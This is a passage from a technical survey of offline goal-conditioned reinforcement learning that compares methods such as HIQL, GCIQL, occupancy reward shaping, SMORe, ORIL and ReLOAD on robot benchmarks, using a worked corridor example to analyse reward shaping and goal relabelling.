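RSIQL compares less favourably with HIQL than Zhang's averages suggest. On 18 OGBench tasks, Zhang reports 51.9 for RSIQL, 48.3 for HIQL and 20.0 for GCIQL. But the row for the four-legged robot in the giant maze lists HIQL at 16, where Park and colleagues report 65. The scores in that row seem to have shifted by one column. With 65 instead of 16, HIQL averages 51.0, almost the same as RSIQL. HIQL also scores higher on seven of the nine tasks that use camera images. RSIQL does need less computation. Training on one very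 large maze took 2.8 hours, compared with 4.5 for HIQL, and RSIQL needs no high-level policy when the robot acts.

It is also unclear how far from the goal the extra credit reaches. If $\bar V$ were exact, a move on the shortest route, $d$ steps from the goal, would pass Zhang's test only if $\gamma^{d-k} > \delta$. With Zhang's settings of $k = 25$ and $\delta = 0.6$ and a discount of 0.99, that limits the credit to about the last 75 steps. On longer routes, the gains may come from better values near the goal, or from errors in $\bar V$ that happen to help. Errors can also do harm, because a detour that $\bar V$ wrongly rates as progress is no longer penalised. Zhang notes that the modified reward, unlike potential-based shaping, does not guarantee the same optimal policy.

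### When distant goals weaken the policy

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) show in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that long routes also affect the policy directly. They trained policies on relabelled goals at various distances, then tested them using a planner that already knew the solution. The planner gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so every policy had the same short trips to make. Even so, cloned policies did much worse if their training had included more distant goals. Policies trained with a value function got worse by a smaller amount, which depended on the training objective.

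Their explanation is that a distant goal reveals little about which action to take now. Suppose the corridor log contains the runs 4-3-4-5-6 and 4-5-4-5-6. After one step, the robot is in cell 3 in one run and cell 5 in the other, so using that state as the goal reveals whether it first went left or right. From the second step on, both runs are 4-5-6, so no goal taken from that part reveals the first move.

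Zhou and colleagues make this precise with a bound on how much a goal can change the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid S,G),\,\beta(\cdot \mid S)\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q(S,G)^2]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A;G \mid S).$$

The left side measures how far the policy that training aims for, $\pi^*$, is from $\beta$, the recorded behaviour ignoring the goal. On the right, $\Delta_Q$ is the gap in value between the best and worst recorded actions, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly values affect the policy. The last term is the mutual information between action and goal, or how much knowing the goal helps to predict the action. Both terms on the right shrink as goals get further away, and cloning has only the mutual information term.

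The bound explains why a policy might ignore distant goals, but not why it would also neglect nearby ones. To investigate this, Zhou and colleagues measured how much a policy's action changes when the goal or the current state changes slightly. Training on more distant goals made the action less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state, including in tests with nearby goals.

Their remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, first trains a teacher policy on nearby goals only. A student policy for distant goals then learns to copy the teacher's actions and also the way those actions respond to small changes in the state. Zhou and colleagues added this to SAW, a 2025 method that already copied the actions:

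| Task | Best of Park and colleagues' six | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 12 | 35 | 39 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Robot arm, four cubes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 95 | 9 | 15 |

The gain on three cubes is good evidence that the policy's sensitivity matters, since the change specifically targets that sensitivity. The maze gains are harder to interpret because a difference in network architecture may account for part of them, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires considerably more computation and still performs far worse than GCIQL on the button puzzle.

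Random goals make the problem worse. When Zhou and colleagues replaced between 25% and 75% of the training goals with unrelated states, every algorithm's performance fell. In the corridor example, however, a table of values needed such goals for stitching. As a compromise, OGBench uses them mainly to train the value function. Park and colleagues found that this usually works better, even on tasks where the arm must combine pieces of different runs. They find the result unsatisfying because the policy never trains on those combinations of state and goal and has to rely on its network to generalise.

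### Unreachable goals

Many random goals cannot be reached from the state they are paired with, so much of the learner's training uses pairs with no route to learn. Some methods search a graph of the recorded states for reachable goals, but this becomes impractical with large datasets or complex states. Yang and Pajarinen instead train a classifier to estimate which goals are reachable and sample those more often.

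The classifier has known examples only of reachable pairs, each made up of a state and a later state from the same run. A random pair may or may not be reachable. For example, cell 1 and the dock never occur in the same run, though the robot can get from one to the other. Treating every random pair as unreachable would teach the classifier to reject the pairs that require stitching.

Yang and Pajarinen correct for this with positive-unlabelled learning. Let $\eta$ be the share of random pairs that are reachable, and let $\ell$ be the classifier's loss for answering "unreachable". The random pairs are a mixture, so the contribution of the truly unreachable ones is

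$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unreachable}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[\ell] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reachable}}[\ell].$$

Both terms on the right can be estimated from the log once $\eta$ has a value. The method also keeps the difference from going below zero, because a negative difference would encourage overfitting.

Yang and Pajarinen tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks with a robot arm or a many-fingered hand. The largest gain they highlight is nearly 50% over the baseline, on a task where the hand turns a block. The method works with several standard offline algorithms, but its only input is the learned Q-value of the pair. If the Q-function does not yet reflect that cell 1 connects to the dock, the classifier will rate the dock as unreachable from there, and the learner will train on that pair less often.

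### Lucky outcomes

GCIVL, HIQL and QRL have a further weakness when the same action can have different results. Suppose the only recorded move from some cell is a chute that drops the robot in the dock half the time and in a dead end otherwise. The true value of that cell is 0.45. GCIVL applies its lopsided loss directly to the outcomes, so at $\tau = 0.9$ it estimates 0.81, the value of a guaranteed two-step route to the dock. GCIQL averages over the outcomes first and gets 0.45.

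OGBench tests this with a maze whose teleporters send the robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. With the four-legged robot, HIQL scores 91 in an ordinary maze of the same size and 42 in the teleporter maze. QRL's score falls from 75 to 35. The score of CRL, which estimates how often the recorded runs reached the goal, falls less, from 83 to 53. With the point robot, QRL's score falls from 86 to 4. But GCIVL has the same optimistic bias as HIQL, and its score with the four-legged robot rises from 16 to 39. The teleporters change more than the amount of randomness, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bias.

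A learner that averages over outcomes avoids this bias, but GCIQL, which does this, still scores only 35 in the teleporter maze. Park and colleagues regard handling chance correctly while still breaking long routes into subgoals as an open problem.

### Target states that demand too much

A robot trained with any of these methods can reach the target and still do something the designer didn't ask for, because a full state includes details that don't matter. Suppose the corridor robot has an arm, and the state records whether the arm is up or down. The designer copies the target from a reading taken in the dock, when the arm happened to be up. A robot that arrives with its arm down then gets no reward. If no recorded run raises the arm, a pessimistic learner gives every other state a value of 0 for this target and never learns to deliver. If some runs do raise it, the robot may take extra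 time to raise its arm, or hit a shelf.

OGBench's goals have the same problem. The state of its four-legged robot has 29 numbers, but success depends only on the robot's position. In the manipulation tasks, success doesn't depend on the arm's pose or the cubes' orientation. The agent therefore trains to match details that don't affect its score.

One solution is to compare only the features that matter. Yang and Pajarinen assume a known function $\phi$ that extracts these features from a state, and they allow a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

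$$r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2 < \epsilon, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Relabelling works as before, except that the goal is now $\phi$ of the later state. If $\phi$ returns only the cell, any run that ends in the dock is an example of reaching it, whatever the arm was doing. All states that satisfy the condition form a goal set.

The designer still has to choose $\phi$, and any feature it leaves out has no effect on whether the goal counts as reached. If $\phi$ returns only the position, a robot that drops its cargo on the way still succeeds. Some goal sets, such as Fan and colleagues' example of "any warehouse in the Bay Area", are also hard to describe with a target and a tolerance. For these, the designer needs either a rule for deciding which states belong to the set or examples of states that do.

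OGBench also offers versions of its tasks in which the goal contains only the relevant features. Park and colleagues published no scores for them, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from irrelevant details.

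## Building dense rewards from distances in the data

Sparse hindsight rewards provide little guidance in states far from the goal. Reward shaping makes the reward denser, for instance by rewarding the agent for each step closer to the goal.

### Bonuses that keep the best policy

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 4 with a delivery for the dock, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward the dock, with no penalty for moving away. Going straight to the dock earns two bonuses and the arrival reward, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Shuttling between cells 4 and 5 forever earns a bonus on every second move, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the best policy under the new reward never delivers.

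Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The remedy is to charge for retreating exactly what advancing earned, after discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add

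$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the dock, so cells 4, 5 and 6 have potentials of −2, −1 and 0. Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, moving from 5 to 6 earns 1, and moving back from 5 to 4 costs 0.8. The direct route gains 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 from shaping. The shuttling robot gains 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 per round trip, and the discounted sum of these gains is 0.38/0.19, which is also 2. The dock route therefore wins by the 0.81 that it earns for arriving.

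The two totals agree because the potentials of all the states in between cancel. Over $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term disappears if the robot goes on for ever, or if it stops in a state with potential 0, and the second is the same for every route from $s_0$. Klassen shows the same thing with the Bellman equation. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and regrouping gives

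$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big],$$

so $Q - \Phi$ is the Q-function for the shaped reward. Every action in $s$ loses the same amount, and the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

The potential has to be 0 where an episode ends. Suppose the designer lowers every potential by 10, so that the dock has −10 and cell 4 has −12, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock. The shuttling robot then collects 12 from shaping, while the delivering robot collects 12 − 0.81 × 10 = 3.9 from shaping and 0.81 for the delivery, so shuttling is again the better choice. A learned potential can easily have this fault, because a neural network does not necessarily output 0 at the goal.

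Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can make the best policy worse in some environment. None of the learned rewards below has the form of $F$, so each needs its own assumptions.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. With $\Phi = V$, a move from cell 5 to the dock gets a reward of 0, a move from 5 back to 4 gets $-0.171$, and the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. The designer doesn't know $V$, but may be able to approximate it. In one of the grid worlds in Klassen's slides, moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent must collect flags in order, and the potential depends on how many flags remain.

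Potential-based shaping, though, only has the same effect as starting the backups from $\Phi$ instead of zero. An exact, table-based version of implicit Q-learning (IQL) would learn the same policy with or without shaping, because its expectiles and Q-values both shift by $\Phi(s)$ and the weights on the recorded actions depend only on the difference between them. Any benefit offline must therefore come from smaller errors in the neural networks.

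### Distances from a graph of reachable states

In a maze, a straight line to the goal may run through a wall, so the distance has to come from the recorded moves. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Policies Offline with Self-Supervised Reward Shaping* (Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method for learning such distances offline, without rewards or examples of the designer's goals.

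The method first labels each pair of states $(s_i, s_j)$ 1 if both states belong to the same run and $s_j$ comes at most $\tau$ steps after $s_i$, and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ was 5 in the maze, 2 for a walking robot and 10 for a robot arm. A classifier $R(s,s')$ then learns to predict the labels. The order of the pair matters, because a robot that can fall over in one step may need many steps to get up.

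Some of the 0 labels are wrong, because the robot can often move between states from different runs. The classifier also doesn't distinguish between distances beyond its threshold, since states 20 and 200 steps away both have the label 0.

Mezghani and colleagues handle long distances by building a directed graph. They go through the log and keep a state as a node only if the classifier scores it below 0.5 in both directions against every node kept so far. This spreads the nodes evenly, even if the robot spent most of its time in one corner. For each recorded transition $s \to s'$, they find the node from which $s$ is easiest to reach and the node that is easiest to reach from $s'$, and draw an edge from the first to the second.

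The reward for a transition that ends in $s'$ is minus the sum of a global and a local distance:

$$r = -\big(d_{\text{graph}}(s',g) + 1 - R(s',g)\big),$$

where $d_{\text{graph}}$ is the length of the shortest path between the nodes nearest to $s'$ and $g$. Suppose that $\tau = 1$, the classifier is perfect and every corridor cell is a node. With the dock as the goal, moving right from cell 4 earns −1, for one edge still to go, and moving left earns −4, for three edges and a local distance of 1. A sparse reward would be the same for both. The graph also contains a path from cell 1 to the dock, although no single run does.

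This reward gives the robot no incentive to shuttle. If the moves are deterministic and the distances exact, a robot that starts $d$ steps from the goal can't be nearer than $d - t$ after $t$ steps, and the shortest route achieves that minimum at every step. This may not hold if the distances are wrong. When parts of the graph are disconnected, for example, Mezghani and colleagues join them at the pair of nodes with the highest classifier score, although no recorded transition supports that edge. In the corridor, such an edge could add the missing move from cell 3 to cell 2, whether or not the robot can make it.

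Mezghani and colleagues tested the method in three simulations and trained each agent with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that can learn from stored transitions. They compared the method with offline versions of Hindsight Experience Replay and their own implementation of the Actionable Model, which both use sparse rewards.

- In a U-shaped maze with four rooms and data from random movement, the shaped reward gave the highest overall success rate. The Actionable Model reached goals only in the first room.
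- A two-legged walker had to take up 12 yoga poses, with data from an exploration algorithm that used no task rewards. The new method did best overall. It mastered lying down and lunging but made no progress on a headstand.
- A robot arm had to push a puck to a target and finish with its hand in the right place. The new method had the smallest average error. Hindsight replay placed the puck about as well but was less precise with the hand.

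The graph improves results on distant goals. When the reward used only the local distance, the maze agent did slightly better near the start but worse in the two farthest rooms. Making the graph directed raised success in the maze by 11%. In the walker simulation, the shortest path in an undirected graph made the robot flip backwards onto its head, apparently because the data contained a fall that followed the same path in reverse. With the directed graph, the robot stood up first and then leaned forward.

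The comparison with the sparse methods isolates the effect of the reward less well than these ablations do, because Mezghani and colleagues also used the graph to create training examples. They added intermediate nodes as extra goals, and they added transitions from the dataset that lay along the path to the original goal. Both additions helped the walker, so the reward alone may not explain the full gain. The shaped reward does seem to have shortened the horizon over which the agent has to plan, since tuning selected a discount of 0.90 for it in the maze and 0.99 for the sparse rewards.

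The method also depends on data that cover the states well, which Mezghani and colleagues call its main limitation. Random movement covers a small maze, but a robot arm moving at random is unlikely to stack three cubes.

### Rewards from a model of the future

Adding many short distances to get a long one also adds up their errors. In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure long distances directly, with a model of all the states the recorded robot went on to visit.

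For a recorded state and action, choose a random number of steps into the future, with nearer steps more likely, and note where the robot is then. The distribution of the answers is the occupancy measure,

$$d(s^+ \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge 1}\gamma^{k-1}\,P(s_{t+k} = s^+ \mid s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates how much of this distribution lies at the goal. Venugopal and colleagues use all of it, including the states that are merely near the goal, and reward an action by minus the squared Wasserstein distance between the distribution and the goal. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of moving one distribution onto another. Since the goal is a single point, all of the probability has to go there, and the squared distance is simply an average:

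$$W_2^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim d(\cdot \mid s,a)}\,\lVert s^+ - g \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the goal is the dock and, apart from a few stray moves, the recorded robot always moves right until it reaches the dock, then waits there. If it moves right from cell 4, it spends one step in cell 5 (weight 0.1) and then reaches the dock, so the reward is −0.1. If it makes a stray move left instead, it passes through cells 3, 4 and 5, and the reward is −(0.1 × 9 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.081 × 1) = −1.34. The move right therefore has the higher reward at the first step, without any backups.

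The training has three stages:

1. Learn the occupancy measure by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic samples. Draw a noise point $x_0$ and a future state $x_1$, and pick a point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on the line between them. The network $v(t,s,a,x_t)$ learns the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. For states beyond the next one, it learns from its own predictions at the next recorded state and action, much as a Bellman backup does, so it can combine runs that cross.
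2. Fit a second network to the reward. Computing the exact distance would be slow, so Venugopal and colleagues use the error that the velocity network makes when the target is the goal: $$\hat r(s,a,g) = -\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(t,s,a,x_t) - (g - x_0) \rVert^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t g.$$ The error is small if the learned velocities already lead to $g$. A constant multiple of it is an upper bound on $W_2^2$.
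3. Train an offline learner on the new rewards. Venugopal and colleagues use goal-conditioned IQL (GCIQL).

They tested the method on 13 OGBench tasks, again with five goals and eight training runs each. The graph reward in the table is Mezghani and colleagues' method, also with GCIQL as the learner. The last column shows Occupancy Reward Shaping. All numbers are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Sparse reward (GCIQL) | HIQL | Graph reward | Occupancy reward |
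|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 34 | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 72 | 30 | 56 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, random exploration | 1 | 0 | 38 | 22 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 40 | 6 | 17 | 45 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 7 | 3 | 18 | 37 |
| Robot arm, three cubes, noisy data | 2 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Button puzzle, 4×4 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 70 |
| Button puzzle, 4×4, noisy data | 29 | 3 | 50 | 56 |
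| Button puzzle, 4×5 | 14 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Button puzzle, 4×6 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Button puzzle, 4×6, noisy data | 18 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| Cube, drawer, window and locks | 51 | 38 | 56 | 80 |
| Cube, drawer, window and locks, noisy data | 26 | 25 | 34 | 40 |
| Mean | 20.0 | 20.0 | 35.8 | 44.2 |

With the same learner, the occupancy reward raises the mean to 2.2 times that of the sparse reward. It helps most with the three cubes and in the mazes, and hardly at all on the largest button puzzles. Venugopal and colleagues expect it to help little on tasks like a long combination lock, where almost every action leads to future states far from the goal.

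Despite its age, the graph method came second overall when Venugopal and colleagues gave it the same mix of current, later and random goals as the other methods. In its original form, it had scored close to 0 on these tasks, even with GCIQL as the learner. Much of the difference between published methods may therefore come from how they choose training goals.

Some of the occupancy reward's advantage may come from tuning. Venugopal and colleagues chose IQL's expectile $\tau$ for each task but kept Park and colleagues' published settings for GCIQL with sparse rewards. Raising $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts success from 56% to 1% in the giant maze but increases it from 4% to 37% with three cubes. A designer who cannot try out policies would have trouble finding the right value. Comparisons across papers are also risky, since SAW scores 48 in the giant maze in Venugopal and colleagues' results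 and 73 in Zhou and colleagues'.

Other experiments support the idea behind the reward. On expert runs through the giant maze, Venugopal and colleagues added noise to the calculated values and counted how often the value fell when it should have risen. At low noise, the occupancy reward produced about a tenth as many of these errors as the sparse reward. GCIQL did worse with straight-line distance as the reward than with no shaping. Using the occupancy reward directly as the Q-function also did worse on the task with a drawer, window and locks, so the learner still needs to add up rewards over time. The method needs two extra networks, which take 14 and 8 milliseconds per training step, compared with about 7 for the policy.

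### Three tasks from a fusion reactor

Venugopal and colleagues also applied the method to a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They used about 50,000 recorded samples from DIII-D in San Diego. The policy sets four actuators, including heating power and gas injection, to keep one property of the plasma close to a target. The score is the negative of the accumulated distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better.

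| Plasma property | Occupancy reward | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised pressure | −44.8 | −45.3 (HIQL) |
| Electron density | −26.9 | −25.6 (GCIQL with multi-step returns) |
| Ion rotation | −22.4 | −24.4 (HIQL) |

Venugopal and colleagues ran the policies in a learned model of the plasma, not on the reactor itself, because they couldn't get experiment time at short notice. The paper still presents these results as evidence that the method works in the real world. Only the third difference looks like a real advantage, as the first two are well within the uncertainty of four training runs. The method is more consistent across tasks than HIQL, which scores −49.8 on density, and multi-step GCIQL, which scores −88.7 on pressure. The comparison doesn't include ordinary sparse-reward GCIQL, so it doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

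### When the occupancy reward changes the best policy

The occupancy reward is not a difference of potentials, so the proof of Ng and colleagues does not apply to it. Venugopal and colleagues prove separately that the best policy under this reward still takes the shortest route to the goal, but their proof relies on four assumptions that can each fail.

The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics. When the dynamics are random, a reward based on squared distance penalises risk. An action that always leaves the robot three cells short of the goal gets −9, while one that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the robot five cells short averages −12.5. The sparse reward would rank the second action higher, because only that action ever succeeds. The tokamak data come from a system with random dynamics, so the guarantee doesn't cover those tasks.

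The goal must also be reachable, and every relevant state must have an action that brings the robot one step nearer to it. If the goal is behind a locked door, the reward is still highest where the future states are closest to the goal in a straight line, so the robot may wait at the wall.

A third assumption is that straight-line distance increases with the number of steps to the goal. Mazes violate this assumption, because two cells on either side of a wall are close together but may be a hundred steps apart. The method still gets good results in mazes. A likely reason is that when the robot is on the wrong side of a wall, the rest of its recorded trajectory leads away from the goal, which raises the average distance.

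The last assumption concerns any two states A and B where A is one step nearer to the goal. The recorded behaviour must lead from A to a state no farther from the goal than the state it leads to from B. This fails at any goal that the recorded robot usually enters and then leaves, as it normally does when the goal comes from the middle of a run. If the robot that walks right to the dock is given cell 3 as its goal, stepping onto the goal from cell 2 gets a reward of −6.98, because the recorded robot then carries on to the dock. A stray step back to cell 1 gets −6.14, because it delays the overshoot. If arrival ends the episode, going to cell 3 is still best, since every extra step adds more negative reward. But if the episode continues, the best policy moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and never visits the goal.

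The proof also concerns the exact Wasserstein distance, while the policy learns from an upper bound on it that two networks approximate. An upper bound can rank two actions incorrectly even if every assumption holds.

### Discriminators and scores

Another way to get a dense reward is to compare the states in the log with the states that count as reaching the goal. GoFAR, a method from 2022, trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability $c(s,g)$ that a pair of state and goal is an example of success rather than an ordinary pair from the data. If $q$ is the distribution of successful pairs and $\rho$ that of the data, a perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of each satisfies

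$$\frac{c(s,g)}{1-c(s,g)} = \frac{q(s,g)}{\rho(s,g)}.$$

The learner uses this density ratio, or more often its logarithm, as a pseudo-reward. Maximising this reward pushes the policy to spend its time where successes are common.

In the corridor, a perfect discriminator would give a reward no denser than a hindsight reward. When the goal is the dock, $q$ is zero in every other cell, so the ratio is too. Intermediate rewards appear only because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar states, and these outputs may or may not be a useful guide.

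*Score Models for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Sikchi, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) argues that errors in the discriminator compound. A wrong ratio produces a wrong reward, backups spread the error to earlier states, and an offline agent cannot discover it by acting. The risk is greatest when successful states are rare in the data, because the discriminator then has few examples of the states where its output matters most.

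Their alternative, SMORe, has no discriminator and no explicit reward. It looks for the policy whose visits, mixed with the recorded data, best match the transitions that lead to the goal, mixed with the same data:

$$\min_\pi\; D\big(\beta d^\pi + (1-\beta)\rho \,\big\|\, \beta q + (1-\beta)\rho\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how different two distributions are, $d^\pi$ is the distribution of the policy's visits, $q$ and $\rho$ now also include the action, and $\beta$ is 0.5 in the experiments. An offline learner cannot sample $d^\pi$, so the method uses an equivalent form of the problem that doesn't require it. A network learns a score $S(s,a,g)$ for how important an action is for reaching the goal. This score is neither a reward nor a probability. Training raises the score of transitions that arrive at $g$ and lowers the score of actions that the current policy would choose. It also keeps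 $S(s,a,g)$ close to $\gamma$ times the score at the next state, which spreads the signal backwards from the goal. The policy imitates recorded actions with high scores.

SMORe had the highest return on 11 of 12 simulated tasks with robot arms, a robot hand and running robots. The same experiments suggest that GoFAR's discriminator added little, since IQL with plain hindsight rewards did better than GoFAR on six of the tasks, worse on five and equally badly on one.

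To test their objection, Sikchi and colleagues reduced the share of expert data from 5% to 1% on seven manipulation tasks. GoFAR's average return fell by 36%, from 16.2 to 10.3, and SMORe's by 16%, from 26.0 to 21.8. Nearly three-quarters of GoFAR's loss came from two tasks in which the arm had to pick up or push an object. Its return fell by about 30% on two of the three tasks that only required reaching a position, and didn't fall on the third. The larger losses on the harder tasks are consistent with the discriminator failing where successes are hard to find, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect.

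SMORe's lead did not carry over to longer tasks. In experiments by Venugopal and colleagues, it averaged 2.8 on the 13 OGBench tasks, while GCIQL with a sparse reward averaged 20.0. Avoiding a separate discriminator evidently does not solve the problem of distant goals.

### The goal is still an input

All these rewards encode how to reach a given state, but not which state the designer wants. The graph, the occupancy model and the discriminator each take $g$ as an input, so the same trained network gives distances to the dock, to cell 3 or to any other recorded state. If someone enters the wrong target, a dense reward will help the robot reach the wrong place. Progress learned from videos of one task is different, because the choice of videos gives some evidence about the goal.

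The choice of distance can also introduce unintended preferences into the reward. Suppose the corridor robot's state lists its cell and the angle of its arm in degrees. Being five cells from the target adds 25 to the squared distance, while an arm that is off by 90 degrees adds 8,100. Unless the designer rescales the state or leaves the arm out, the occupancy reward will depend mostly on the arm's angle, even though the instruction only mentioned the dock.

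## Inferring rewards from demonstrations, rankings and video

The methods below infer rewards from demonstrations, rankings and video. All the experiments with demonstrations and rankings are offline. For most of the video methods, the only evidence of success comes from online training, where the agent keeps acting while it learns.

### Demonstrations and unlabelled successes

Suppose a person drives the corridor robot from cell 3 to the dock. The designer now has the demonstration 3-4-5-6 and the three unlabelled runs 1-2-3-4, 4-5-6 and 5-4-3. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, introduced an early method for such data, called ORIL:

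1. Train a network $R(s)$ to return 1 for states from demonstrations and 0 for states from unlabelled runs.
2. Use $R(s)$ as the reward for every transition in both datasets.
3. Train an offline learner on the result. ORIL's learner imitates a recorded action only if it rates that action above the policy's own choice.

The first step mislabels some states. The unlabelled run 4-5-6 also reaches the dock, but its states get the label 0, so they are false negatives. The network is a discriminator like GoFAR's, so if training draws equally from both sources, its best output is

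$$R(s) = \frac{d_E(s)}{d_E(s) + d_U(s)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_U$ are the frequencies of $s$ in the demonstrations and in the unlabelled runs. The dock makes up a quarter of the demonstrated states and a tenth of the unlabelled ones, so its reward is 0.71. If the unlabelled robot had been more successful and spent half its time in the dock, the reward would fall to 0.33. A better log makes the goal look worse.

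Żołna and colleagues correct for this with positive-unlabelled learning, which Yang and Pajarinen later applied to reachable goals. Here $\eta$ is the share of unlabelled states that resembles the demonstrations, and the corrected loss is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log R] + \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-R)].$$

The best reward is now $\eta\,d_E(s)/d_U(s)$, as long as this is at most 1. It is the probability that an unlabelled visit to $s$ belongs to the successful share. With $\eta = 0.4$, the dock's reward rises to 1, and cells 3, 4 and 5 get 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Halving $\eta$ to 0.2 would halve all four rewards. The designer has to supply $\eta$. Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 for every task, although only about a quarter of their recorded robot-arm runs succeeded.

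They tested ORIL offline on simulated tasks. For each robot-arm task they had 8,000 runs, of which between 161 and 298 successful ones served as demonstrations. Two of the tasks show how much each part of the method contributes:

| Training method | Return, sliding task | Return, stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all runs | 103 | 210 |
| Imitate demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrated states, 0 for all others | 58 | 208 |
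| Learned reward without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with positive-unlabelled learning | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows the result when the network memorises which states came from demonstrations. To prevent this, Żołna and colleagues randomly altered the training images and trained the reward on only half of the unlabelled runs. The correction for false negatives then adds 41 and 25 points. Żołna and colleagues describe ORIL's performance as close to that of the true reward, but it falls almost 100 points short on the sliding task.

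ORIL also rewards the agent for being where the demonstrator was, including on the way to the goal. With the corridor rewards for $\eta = 0.4$, a robot that starts in cell 4 and shuttles between cells 4 and 5 forever gets a return of 4.2. If arrival ends the episode, going straight to the dock yields only 1.4. The robot-arm tasks avoided this problem because every episode lasted 400 steps, and a successful run spent at least half of them with the task solved. If episodes end at the goal, the designer would have to lower all the rewards so that delay reduces the return.

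### Distillation error as a reward

False negatives disappear if the reward model never trains on the unlabelled runs. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, do this with a method called ReLOAD. It starts with a network $f$ whose weights are random and stay fixed. A second network $g$ learns to reproduce the output of $f$, but only on demonstrated transitions. The reward for a recorded transition is then

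$$r(s,s') = -\lVert f(s,s') - g(s,s')\rVert^2.$$

The error should be small for transitions that resemble the demonstration and larger for others, because $g$ was not trained on those. The method does not need a record of the demonstrator's actions, and computing the rewards takes less than a minute.

The reward measures how familiar a move is from the demonstration. In the corridor, the unlabelled run 4-5-6 earns rewards near 0, as it should. But the moves from cell 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 score as badly as the move back from 5 to 4, because none of them appear in the demonstration, even though the robot needs the first two to deliver from cell 1. An equally good route that the demonstrator never took would also score badly.

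Chaudhary and Behera support this with a theorem that the average error is higher on the unlabelled data than on expert data. They assume that some unfamiliar transitions have a high error and conclude that the average over all unfamiliar transitions is at least as high. This does not follow, since $g$ may predict the rest well. Even a correct version would only compare averages, so it couldn't guarantee that the reward ranks two particular transitions correctly.

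The offline results are still strong. D4RL is a standard collection of offline datasets, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, with a single demonstration, ReLOAD averages 81.5, ORIL 48.2, and IQL with the true reward 76.9. On six AntMaze datasets, where Chaudhary and Behera subtracted 3 from every reward, ReLOAD averages 70.8 and the true reward 65.2. On tasks with a simulated hand, ReLOAD's gain over the true reward comes almost entirely from two datasets in which the hand turns a pen.

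These experiments use the true reward only to choose the demonstration, which is the recorded run with the highest true return. Without rewards, a person would have to find that run.

### Learning from ranked runs

It may be easier to say which of two runs went better than to demonstrate the task. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, had video games in mind, where studios have plenty of recordings of players with very different skills. TROFI ranks some of the runs, fits a reward to the ranking, labels the whole dataset with it, and trains an offline learner called TD3+BC, which maximises the Q-value while staying close to the recorded actions. The reward model treats the probability that run $\tau_j$ is better than run $\tau_i$ as

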